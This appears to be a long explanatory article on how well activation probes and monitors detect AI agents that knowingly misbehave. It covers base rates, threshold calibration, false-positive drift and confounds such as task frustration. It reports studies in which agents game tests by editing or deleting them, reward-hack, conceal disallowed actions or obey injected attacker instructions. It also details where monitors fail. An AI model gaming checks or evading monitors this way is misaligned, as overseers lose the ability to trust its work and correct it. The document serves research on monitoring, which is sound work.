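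Even for one model on one kind of task, the base rate can depend on what the agent has just seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An investigator who wants a base rate for one of these agents should therefore find out what its neighbors did.

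The experiments also suggest that the rate of misbehavior and the share of it that is done knowingly can move in opposite directions. An agent that copies a cheat marked "accepted" has some reason to think the method is allowed, while one that copies a cheat marked "rejected", as most agents also did, has reason to think it isn't. Vaid measured only what the agents did, so the difference in what they knew is only a conjecture, but a probe tested on one group could easily give misleading rates for the other.

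Counts of misbehavior can also be wrong. AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cheating. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly describes its figures on cheating in evaluations as detections by its current tool, not absolute claims about any model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in coding tasks so that a program can detect whether the agent used them. This makes the count of misbehavior more reliable, but the program can't determine whether the agent thought using them was legitimate.

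*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting from an agent's early steps whether it will go on to do something unethical, assumes that 8% of cases are bad. This figure is the share of malicious queries among those that users send to chatbots, so it measures neither how often models misbehave nor whether they know they are misbehaving. The paper acknowledges that it isn't the rate of model misbehavior and uses it as the closest available proxy. To illustrate the base-rate fallacy, the paper calculates that at this prevalence, a detector that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 90% of good ones is right in 44% of its alerts.

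The benchmark's comparison cases suit screening better than random chat would. Each unethical series of steps has an ethical counterpart for the same task, so a detector can't succeed merely by recognizing the topic. But because the counterparts are ethical, a false-positive rate from them would measure how often a detector flags innocent work that looks like the beginning of misconduct. An investigator would still need to know how often it flags misconduct committed by mistake.

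### How often do they know?

The closest published figures for how often a model knowingly misbehaves in real use come from Anthropic's system card. In internal testing, earlier versions of Mythos Preview took actions they appeared to recognize as disallowed, and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Automated monitoring of transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, found clear cover-ups at a rate below one in a million, and no clear case involving the final version.

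If the base rate were one in a million, the hypothetical probe, with its 90% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate, would produce about 11,000 false alerts for every correct one. But one in a million is probably too low a base rate for knowing misbehavior, because it excludes cases where a model knowingly breaks a rule without trying to hide it, as well as cover-ups that were unclear or that the monitoring missed. Anthropic adds that the rate may be higher in settings where covering up is a more obvious option.

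*BAITBENCH* has much higher rates, because it gives agents a tempting shortcut every time. Averaged over its two main judges, 57.1% of runs counted as reward hacking. Its definition intentionally covers both deliberate exploitation and ordinary optimization that ends up fitting the test data instead of the real problem, so the 57.1% includes runs in which the agent may not have known it was misbehaving.

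*BAITBENCH* used another language model to judge awareness from what the agents had written. The share of reward-hacking runs classed as "aware" depends almost entirely on the definition. It is 17% if only open doubts about validity count, 59% if identifying the shortcut also counts, and 92% if general remarks about overfitting count too.

Each of these could serve as an investigator's base rate. If the alert's likelihood ratio stayed at the invented value of 3, the posterior would be 37% with the strictest definition, 81% with the middle one and 97% with the loosest. But the ratio would also change, because a different definition moves runs from one group to the other. Only the strictest definition comes close to requiring that the agent represent its action as wrong, and even an agent that doubts its method may consider it poor statistics rather than misconduct.

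What agents write also doesn't reliably show what they represent internally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly questioned its method in 35% of its reward-hacking runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 1%. DeepSeek may have been less aware of the problem, or less inclined to write its doubts down. *BAITBENCH* compared runs in which the same agent cheated on the same task with and without a rule against misleading shortcuts. The share of runs containing an open doubt was 10% without the rule and 27% with it. The agents may have learned from the rule that the shortcut was wrong, or used its wording to describe a problem they had already noticed.

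When AISI asked models afterward about their attempted cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed. AISI thinks the latter answer may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding. The models' reasoning during the tests is closer in time to the act, but they often wrote nothing about the cheating there. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol's remarks are good evidence of knowing misbehavior. Mythos Preview knew the rule but apparently did not think breaking it was wrong in that instance, so its misbehavior was not knowing by the definition used here, though many people would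 disagree.

To get a base rate for screening from these figures, a developer has to multiply the rate of misbehavior by the share of it that is knowing. Both numbers should come from the same model and setting, but hardly any published pair does. As an illustration, suppose *BAITBENCH*'s strictest share, 17%, held for the agents in Gray Swan's tests, and the invented probe fired on 90% of knowing misbehavior, 30% of unknowing misbehavior and 1% of harmless runs. About 9% of alerts would then correctly flag knowing misbehavior for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a cheating rate of 0.8%, compared with about 37% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has a rate of 62.8%.

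An investigation that starts from a 17% base rate also gives 37%. When a model misbehaves in most of its runs, harmless runs produce so few of the alerts that screening and investigation give nearly the same result. Better performance on harmless text would then hardly help, because nearly all the false alerts would come from misbehavior that the model did not recognize as wrong.

### Estimating the base rate from the alerts

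A developer without a published base rate can try to work one out from the probe's own alerts. If *p* is the share of transcripts with knowing misbehavior, the alerts come partly from those transcripts and partly from the rest:

alert rate = *p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (alert rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

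Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen formula, from *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978). In an invented example, a probe fires on 1.3% of transcripts, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 90%. The estimated base rate is (1.3 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 0.34%. At that base rate, about 23% of the alerts would be correct.

At low base rates, the estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate is really 1.3%, false positives account for every alert and the estimate falls to zero. If it is higher, the formula gives a negative number, so at least one input must be wrong. The true-positive rate matters much less. Halving it to 45% only doubles the estimate, to 0.68%.

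Few developers could rule out a false-positive rate of 1.3%. Suppose they measured the 1% rate on 1,000 harmless transcripts, 10 of which triggered an alert. With so few alerts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the estimate of *p* could range from zero to about 0.9%. Running the probe on millions more of the agent's transcripts would measure the alert rate more precisely but would not reduce this uncertainty.

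Unknowing misbehavior adds a bias that more harmless calibration data would not remove. In the population with three kinds of transcript, the probe fires on 1.205% of transcripts. A developer who corrects only for the 1% false-positive rate on harmless work would estimate that 0.23% of transcripts contain knowing misbehavior, when only 0.1% do. The estimate is too high because it includes the extra alerts from honest mistakes.

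The same formula is less sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate when a developer applies it only to confirmed misbehavior. In the invented population, the probe fires on 210 of those 500 transcripts, or 42%. With a false-positive rate of 30% on unknowing misbehavior, the estimate is 12 / 60, or 20%, which is correct. If the false-positive rate were 33%, the estimate would fall to 16%. If it were 39%, an error of the same three tenths that eliminated the screening estimate, the estimate would fall to 6%. Even so, a developer who had measured the rate on a few hundred honest mistakes could estimate how much of a model's misbehavior is knowing. An investigator would then have both the base rate and the false-positive rate needed.

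## How is the threshold set, and does the stated false-positive rate hold?

The calculations so far have taken the false-positive rate as given. Developers choose a rate, usually 1% or 5%, and then look for a threshold that produces it. That threshold can produce a very different rate on the transcripts a reviewer cares about.

### Percentile thresholds

A developer usually sets the threshold using a set of examples called the calibration set. Suppose it contains 1,000 transcripts, none with knowing misbehavior. The developer runs the probe on all of them and reduces each transcript to one score. A threshold between the tenth-highest and eleventh-highest scores, the 99th percentile, leaves ten transcripts, or 1%, above it. If later innocent transcripts resemble the calibration set, the probe will fire on about 1% of them too.

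If the threshold is set so that 1% of benign transcripts score above it, an agent that produced 100,000 similar transcripts without misbehaving would still trigger about 1,000 alerts. The same procedure would give a 1% false-positive rate to a sarcasm probe or a random number generator. The random number generator would also flag 1% of transcripts that contain misbehavior, so its likelihood ratio would be 1. A low false-positive rate is therefore no evidence that a probe detects misbehavior unless the true-positive rate is well above it.

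Some developers may calibrate the threshold on current traffic without checking that traffic for misbehavior. If they reset it every week, the probe will fire on about 1% of transcripts whatever the agent does, because a rise in misbehavior will raise the threshold instead of the number of alerts. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover a base rate from an alert rate that the developer has fixed.

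Even with a suitable calibration set, a threshold that depends on the ten highest of 1,000 scores is imprecise because so few scores determine it. Ten alerts among 1,000 harmless transcripts give only a rough estimate of the false-positive rate for the same reason.

### A mistake in a well-known deception probe

A threshold set at a percentile gives the intended false-positive rate only if the developer computes the percentile from the same kind of score that is later compared with the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-positive rate. In the AISI paper *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the published performance only by copying a discrepancy in the released code.

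The published method averages the token scores in each response and sets the threshold so that 1% of calibration responses exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all responses and took the 99th percentile. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, detection on the Roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Pooling token scores gives long responses more weight. A 200-token response contributes twenty times as many scores as a 10-token response, although the probe later judges each response once. Suppose a calibration set has 95 responses of 200 tokens and 5 responses of 10 tokens, so the long responses supply 19,000 of the 19,050 token scores. Suppose also that the threshold, set at the 99th percentile of these scores, is 1.0, that no long response averages more than 0.5, and that every short response averages 2.0. The probe then flags all five short responses, so the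 false-positive rate per response is 5%, although only 1% of tokens score above the threshold.

Pooling can also make a threshold too high, because average scores vary less than single-token scores. If all the responses were long and similar, hardly any would average above the 99th percentile of the token scores, so the false-positive rate would be close to zero.

However, the threshold in the released code must have been too low, because detection fell after the correction, which happens only if the threshold rises. Since 1% of calibration responses score above the corrected threshold, more than 1% must have scored above the original one. Cooney and colleagues don't report the original percentage, which affects how strong the evidence from an alert is. A true-positive rate of 96% gives a likelihood ratio of 96 if the false-positive rate is 1%, but 32 if it is 3%. With the corrected threshold,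 the ratio on this dataset is about 73.

This small code change had a surprisingly large effect. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original paper had already warned that thresholds were unstable and that changes such as reading a different layer could greatly alter the share of deceptive responses the probe caught.

### Many chances to fire

As in the earlier example with 50 turns, false alarms accumulate when a monitor checks every step of a transcript. If the false-positive rate per step is *p* and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is

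1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If false positives are independent across steps, a 5% rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive over ten steps, and a 1% rate gives 63% over a hundred. If they aren't independent, the rate per transcript depends on how they cluster. Suppose the rate per step is *p* and a transcript has *n* steps. If the probe fires on all the steps of a transcript or none of them, the rate per transcript is still *p*. If it never fires twice in the same transcript, the rate is *n* × *p*, up to a maximum of 100%. As Gao points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), the rate per transcript can't be worked out from the rate per step alone, even with more data on single steps.

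Compounding across steps also inflates detection rates. A probe that fired at random on 1% of steps would flag 63% of hundred-step transcripts, whether or not the model misbehaved in them.

To keep the false-positive rate at 1% per transcript over a hundred independent steps, a developer would need a rate of about 0.01% per step. A simpler method is to calibrate on the highest score in each transcript. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) does this for a probe that checks whether someone is using Reflection AI's Beam model for cyberattacks. The probe scores every token, and half of the traces (records of whole agent sessions) in the test set are longer than 19,000 tokens. The researchers calibrated on whole traces because a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session.

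Each trace was split into chunks, such as one request or one action. Separate thresholds were first set for what users ask and what the model does, because harmless text of the two kinds scores differently. Both thresholds were then moved by the same amount until the probe flagged at most 5% of 3,846 harmless traces. On new traces from the same sources, the probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless ones, close to the intended rate, and 94.1% of those with harmful content.

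### How many innocent transcripts does a low rate require?

A developer who wants to be confident that the false-positive rate is below some limit needs a minimum number of innocent transcripts. Call the limit α and the number of transcripts *m*, and suppose the developer puts the threshold at the highest of the *m* scores, so that the probe fires on none of them. The true rate could still be above α, but only if none of the *m* transcripts came from the highest-scoring α of all innocent transcripts. Each transcript has a probability of 1 − α of coming from the rest, so the probability that all of them do is (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%:

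(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so *m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| False-positive rate to certify | Innocent transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 20,000 | about 60,000 |

Certifying a false-positive rate takes roughly 3 divided by that rate in negative examples, none of which trigger the probe. The last row gives the false-positive rate that a probe with 95% detection needs to reach a 95% posterior when 1 transcript in 1,000 contains knowing misbehavior. An investigator with a 20% prior needs an alert rate of 1.2% on unknowing misbehavior, and certifying that rate would take about 250 confirmed honest mistakes with no alerts.

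The transcripts also have to be independent. A hundred attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of a hundred tasks, because whatever makes the probe fire on one attempt will often make it fire on the others.

These are the smallest samples that allow any threshold, and with so few transcripts the threshold may be too high for the probe to catch much. With a larger sample, the developer can allow some false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 innocent transcripts and the target false-positive rate is 1%. The percentile method leaves ten transcripts above the threshold, but no more than four can be above it if the developer wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%. The stricter threshold will miss some guilty transcripts that the percentile threshold would catch.

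### What does conformal risk control guarantee?

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold with a mathematical guarantee about the average error. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that check a model's output as the model writes it. A safe output counts as one false alarm if the monitor fires at any point in it, so the false-alarm rate includes errors that accumulate across steps.

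For false alarms, the method amounts to adding one imaginary false alarm to the count. If *k* of *n* safe calibration outputs trigger the monitor at some threshold, the developer may use that threshold only if

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target rate

and chooses the most sensitive threshold that passes. With 1,000 safe outputs and a target of 1%, this allows nine false alarms.

The method guarantees that the false-positive rate is at or below the target on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The rate for the set actually drawn can be higher. For example, with 99 safe outputs and a 1% target, the method puts the threshold at the highest score. If scores never tie, the rate averages exactly 1%, but it exceeds 1% for about 37% of possible calibration sets and 2% for about 14% of them. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the rate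 below the target for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 5%. It usually needs more data and detects less.

The method assumes that raising the threshold never produces more false alarms, which is true of any simple threshold. It also assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probability of what the developer observes. Independent draws from the same population are exchangeable. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) extends the guarantee to AI agents by treating each complete transcript as one example, so the steps within a transcript can depend on one another in any way, as long as the transcripts are exchangeable.

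An investigator usually chooses a transcript because the agent did something wrong, so the transcript is not exchangeable with a calibration set of ordinary work. The false-positive guarantee therefore doesn't limit how often the probe fires on honest mistakes.

The guarantee also doesn't improve the underlying score. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, false alarms stayed within the target on two sets of harmful text and conversations. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs on the set where the score came from a classifier trained for the task, but detection stayed below 80% on the set where it came from a general-purpose safety model.

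### Gao's audit of four monitoring tasks

Gao tested whether activation probes that rank cases well also work as alarms. The audit covers four tasks, none of which is about whether a model knows it is misbehaving:

- recognizing high-stakes conversations, with the data of McKenzie and colleagues
- predicting, before a model writes anything, whether it will refuse a request
- predicting whether an agent will obey an attacker's instruction hidden in the output of a tool, in a test environment called AgentDojo
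- predicting whether an agent that uses a website for managing customer records will fail at its task

For each task, Gao set thresholds on separate innocent cases so that, with 95% confidence, the false-positive rate would be at most 5% or 10%. The table shows how the main activation probes did on new cases.

| Task | Innocent calibration cases | AUROC | False positives / detections at the 5% setting | False positives / detections at the 10% setting |
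|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Website tasks | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The high-stakes probe shows how a small calibration set can lower detection. With 69 innocent conversations, certifying a 5% false-positive rate required setting the threshold at the highest score among them. In the test, the probe had a false-positive rate of only 1% but missed half of the targets. Combining it with a monitor that read the text raised detection to 64.2%. Gao had required at least 80% detection at both settings, and no probe achieved this on any task.

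For the hidden instructions, Gao ran each case ten times. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the agent received the attacker's text, then predicted whether the agent would obey. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor fired on any run in which the agent ignored the attacker, and as a detection if it fired on any run in which the agent obeyed, so the same case could count as both.

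One secondary monitor averaged activations over everything the agent had read. It ranked single attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922. But at the 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once, and it raised no false alarms. Its threshold was the second-highest score among 100 innocent calibration cases, each represented by its highest-scoring safe attempt. Two innocent cases with unusually high scores therefore raised the threshold above the score of every attack in the test. Such outliers barely affect AUROC, because it averages over all pairs of attempts.

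Gao labels the test as having too little data because it had only 38 positive cases, and the plan called for at least 40. The monitor caught none of the 38. If its true detection rate were above 8%, the chance of this would be below 5%.

At the 10% setting, the main activation probe fired on 14 of 75 innocent cases (18.7%). A text monitor fired on 15 (20%), as did a combination of the probe and the monitor, so the problem was not limited to activations. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms from the probe would be about 0.17%, so bad luck in choosing the calibration cases is an unlikely explanation. The test cases used different user tasks from the calibration cases, and innocent attempts at some of those tasks evidently scored higher.

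The false-positive rate on one kind of task can also be much higher than the overall rate. At the 5% setting, the text monitor's false-positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that used the messaging program Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred.

For the website tasks, Gao had 23 innocent calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed to certify even a 10% false-positive rate. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor never fired. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false-positive rate of zero, because any monitor that can't fire has a rate of zero.

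The probe with the highest AUROC can perform worse at the chosen threshold. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically to separate cases at low false-positive rates. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, it raised detection from 77.8% to 81.1% and produced fewer false positives. A similar attempt for a 5% rate reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so the method isn't reliable.

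### When the text or the model changes

Kramár and colleagues saw much larger shifts with their Gemini probes. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of error rates on a validation set, rather than using a percentile, and weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The validation set contained only short prompts, and its ordinary traffic was unrelated to coding. The test set included short coding requests, coding requests with whole code repositories attached (over 900,000 tokens on average), and harmless security conversations that resembled the build-up to an attack.

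| Probe | False positives: short coding prompts | False positives: very long coding prompts | False positives: security conversations | Missed attacks in very long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 1.7% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% |

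A developer who tested only short coding prompts would think all four probes had a false-positive rate of about 1%. On very long prompts, the rates range from 0.5% to 82%. The mean and the maximum have the same weaknesses as in the invented deletion case, on a much larger scale. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It does much better, but its false-positive rate on harmless security conversations is still about 16 times its rate on short coding prompts.

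The false-positive rate can change even when prompts aren't extremely long. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions. A linear probe then flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of the harmless prompts in one collection from real users and 15.2% to 25.6% in another, depending on the model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could push the rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. When the researchers calibrated another detector on equally small samples of real users' prompts, it gave fewer false alarms, so the main problem was the kind of calibration prompt, not the number.

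Calibrating the probe's threshold on real users' prompts lowered its false-positive rate to between 3% and 5%, but it also lowered the average detection rate across twelve kinds of jailbreak. That rate fell from 95.4% to 70.5% for Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% for Vicuna, another open model. As with the corrected deception probe, much of the apparent detection had depended on a threshold that was too low.

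The rate can also change when the prompts stay the same but the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognize harmful prompts and set each threshold for 1% false positives. They then replaced the model with a later version, without changing the probe or the threshold. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

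The largest increase came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.911. Nearly all the scores had shifted upward together, which preserved their order but put many more of them above the threshold. The detection rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, but proportionally much less than the false-positive rate, so the probe's likelihood ratio fell from about 39 to about 5. If 1 prompt in 100 were harmful, the chance that an alert was correct would have fallen from 28% to 5%.

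This problem is fairly easy to fix if the developer has kept the calibration prompts. Shire and Kim ran the old harmless prompts through the new model and recomputed the threshold, which brought the average false-positive rate to within 4% of its target. Checking only for a drop in AUROC would have missed about 98% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A reviewer who finds an alert in an incident log should therefore ask whether anyone has recalibrated the threshold since the model last changed.

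Calibration on whole traces doesn't prevent these shifts either. Alfano and colleagues' cyber-misuse probe came close to its 5% target across the whole test set, but the false-positive rate ranged from 2.5% on synthetic traces to 19.3% on harmless traces from Gray Swan. The 19.3% figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. The same thresholds flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from outside the test set, so a developer can also overestimate the rate.

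The false-positive rate depended even more on what else was in the trace. The probe flagged 0.80% of harmless chunks in traces that were harmless throughout, but 21.0% in traces that also contained something harmful. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, so the likelihood ratio for a single flagged chunk was about 116 using the first rate and 4.4 using the second. When Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged chunks in harmful traces, many seemed harmful, so part of the 21% reflects labeling mistakes. The probe was built to detect misuse by people, and a wrongness probe might behave differently.

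## What else can make a wrongness probe fire?

The cyber-misuse probe fired on apparently harmless chunks about 26 times as often when something else in the trace was harmful. A developer can offset such a shift by raising the threshold, but a reviewer who wants to know whether an agent recognized its action as wrong also has to ask what raised the score. Several possible causes, such as a warning in a file or a long run of failed attempts, are common in transcripts where an agent misbehaves by mistake.

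### Reverse inference

Brain researchers face the same problem. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, criticized an argument he found in nearly every brain-imaging paper, including his own. Researchers see activity in a brain area that was active in earlier studies when people used a certain mental process, and they conclude that the people in their own study must be using that process. Poldrack called this reverse inference. It is logically invalid because other processes may activate the same area, but it can still provide evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the area's selectivity, which is how much more often the area is active when the process is going on than when it isn't.

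To estimate selectivity for Broca's area, a region best known for its role in language, Poldrack searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's area active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 19.1% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Activity there would raise a 50% estimate that a task involved language to only 69%. Smaller regions were more selective, with a ratio of 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for one 40 mm wide.

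*When fixing problems kills personal development*, another brain-imaging paper, reports that many researchers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict. It later turned out that effort activates the same area even without conflict. The case resembles an agent struggling with a failing test. The paper adds that rejecting all reverse inferences because of this finding would be too pessimistic. In research on moral judgment, the closest human counterpart to a wrongness probe, *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* objects that the brain areas involved also take part in many other processes.

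A direction in activation space can be unselective in the same way. The probe's false-positive rate on unknowing misbehavior is an average of its rates in the situations where such misbehavior happens, weighted by how common each situation is. The next table gives an invented breakdown, by situation, of the 400 invented cases of unknowing misbehavior, on which the probe fired 30% of the time.

| Situation | Transcripts | Share on which the probe fires | Alerts |
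|---|---|---|---|
| Many failed attempts | 200 | 45% | 90 |
| A written rule or warning | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Neither | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Total | 400 | 30% | 120 |

Suppose the probe fires on 90% of knowing misbehavior in all three situations, and 20% of the misbehavior in each is knowing. After many failed attempts, an alert has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of knowing misbehavior from 20% to 33%. With neither failed attempts nor a warning, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to 82%. A reviewer who checks the transcript for other likely causes can learn much more from an alert than one who uses the overall figure of 43%, but only after someone has measured how often each cause sets off the probe when the model isn't knowingly misbehaving.

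### Text about wrongdoing, fiction and other people's acts

The simplest alternative explanation is that the probe fires on text about wrongdoing, such as a fraud case the agent is summarizing. A developer can measure this effect by running the probe on transcripts that contain such text but no misconduct by the agent, and comparing the alert rate with the rate on other harmless transcripts of similar length.

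In *AgentDecept*, Google's Gemini wrote the transcripts that the benchmark's falsification probe ranked so well, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. GLM had not falsified anything, so a model that only reads about falsification can evidently produce a signal strong enough for very good ranking. GLM's activations also can't show what Gemini knew beyond what one could infer from the text.

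That is fine if the goal is to find falsified results, but it is a problem for a reviewer who wants to infer awareness from the agent's own activations, because an agent also reads everything it has written so far. One control is to show the same model the same transcript, presented as a log of another agent's work. If the score is just as high when the model is only reviewing the deletion of a test, the original alert is weak evidence of how the agent regarded its own action.

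Fiction and roleplay cause false alerts too. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a common deception probe. Researchers train this probe by giving a model the same factual statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to use the activations on the statement to identify which instruction the model received. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, which led Natarajan and colleagues to suspect that the direction it had learned may not be directly related to strategic deception.

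In another example from Natarajan and colleagues, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes and failed to deal with them promptly. The probe flags a truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may respond to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie. A wrongness probe with the same flaw could fire when an agent disobeys an improper order.

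A developer can check for this with two sets of harmless cases: villains' lines in stories that a user requested, and truthful answers from characters under pressure to lie. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on harmless behaviors such as joking and roleplaying. These probes' scores clustered separately from those of the deception probes. This is some evidence that the deception probes detect more than pretending, even if the standard deception probe often fires on pretending.

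A probe may also respond to somebody else's wrongdoing, as when a user deletes a failing test and asks the agent to run the rest. One control is to compare transcripts that differ only in whether the user or the agent deletes the test. Scores for each token help but can't rule out this explanation, because the probe may be responding to the agent's own description of what the user did.

### Awareness of a risk or a rule

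An agent that notices a risk or a rule may still believe that the rule doesn't apply, that someone has authorized an exception, or that a more important goal justifies the action. A probe trained on examples of rule-breaking could fire in any of these cases.

To test for this, a developer can keep the rule and the action but add permission. For example, the instructions could forbid changes to the tests, and the user could then explicitly lift the ban for one file. When the agent deletes that file, the rule is still in its context, but the agent has good reason to think the deletion is acceptable. If the probe's score is as high as for an unauthorized deletion, that would suggest the probe detects the rule. To test whether the probe responds to risk, the developer could compare an agent that deletes a database on the owner's orders with one that deletes it without permission.

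The wording of the two cases should differ as little as possible, because the permission adds text. A second version could give permission for a different file, so that nearly the same words appear without authorizing the deletion.

### Frustration at a failing task

The best-studied alternative cause is what Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues call task badness, the sense that things are going poorly. They had three open models write short passages about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup. The work went well in some passages and badly in others, but none involved cheating. The models had to show how the work was going through concrete details, without stating it or using emotional language. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of passage, then removed unrelated variation the way Sofroniew and colleagues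 had for emotions.

To check the result, they told each model that its fix had failed the tests *N* times and that the run had taken *M* seconds. The score rose with the number of failures, leveling off at around ten, but barely changed with the number of seconds. A wrongness probe should pass a similar test, with its score rising as an action becomes more clearly wrong and staying the same when an irrelevant detail changes.

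The researchers then gave the models coding tasks with contradictory tests, so that an agent could pass only by cheating. They compared 48 Qwen3.6-27B runs in which the agent cheated with 48 in which it did not. In the cheating runs, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length over the ten turns before the agent first edited a test. It rose by only about 0.2 points over the matching turns of the other runs. The size of the rise distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.77.

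Scores on the "remorseful", "guilty" and "ashamed" directions also rose before the cheating, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.74. But task badness, a direction the researchers built from stories about pianos and backups, predicted cheating at least as well. The emotional part of that direction has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 with the "ashamed" direction, so moving the activations one unit along the first raises the score on the second by about half a unit. The guilt score could therefore rise because the tests keep failing, and a reviewer who saw only that score might wrongly conclude that the agent knew it was about to do something wrong.

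None of this rules out guilt, since an agent that knows it is cheating may also be struggling. A developer could subtract the part of the guilt score that task badness predicts and test whether the remainder still distinguishes knowing from unknowing misbehavior.

The essential comparison is with agents that fail without cheating. In Qwen, 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the probe score at which other runs turned to cheating. If a developer used that score as the threshold and judged each run by its highest score, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.4 (1 / 0.73), even if the probe fired on every run with cheating. The same probe would look far better if it were tested against agents whose work was going smoothly.

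A reviewer who checks only the final turns could even find more signs of trouble in honest agents than in cheating ones. After Qwen tampered with the tests, its task badness fell, reaching 0.8% in the last three turns, while in runs without cheating it was still 5.6% at the end.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also changed task badness directly by steering, which means adding or subtracting the direction while the model runs. The table shows how often Qwen cheated on two tasks. At a dose of 0.25, the vector added or subtracted is a quarter as long as the activation.

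| Change in task badness | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | |
| −0.375 | 10% | |
| −0.25 | 39% | |
| −0.125 | 83% | |
| None | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | | 75% |
| +0.25 | | 87% |

Task badness therefore seems to cause some of the cheating. At doses up to 0.25 in either direction, the agent still recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but the dose changed how long it kept trying honest fixes. A state can make cheating more likely without changing what the agent understands about the tests, so a probe for that state could predict cheating well without measuring whether the agent thinks cheating is wrong.

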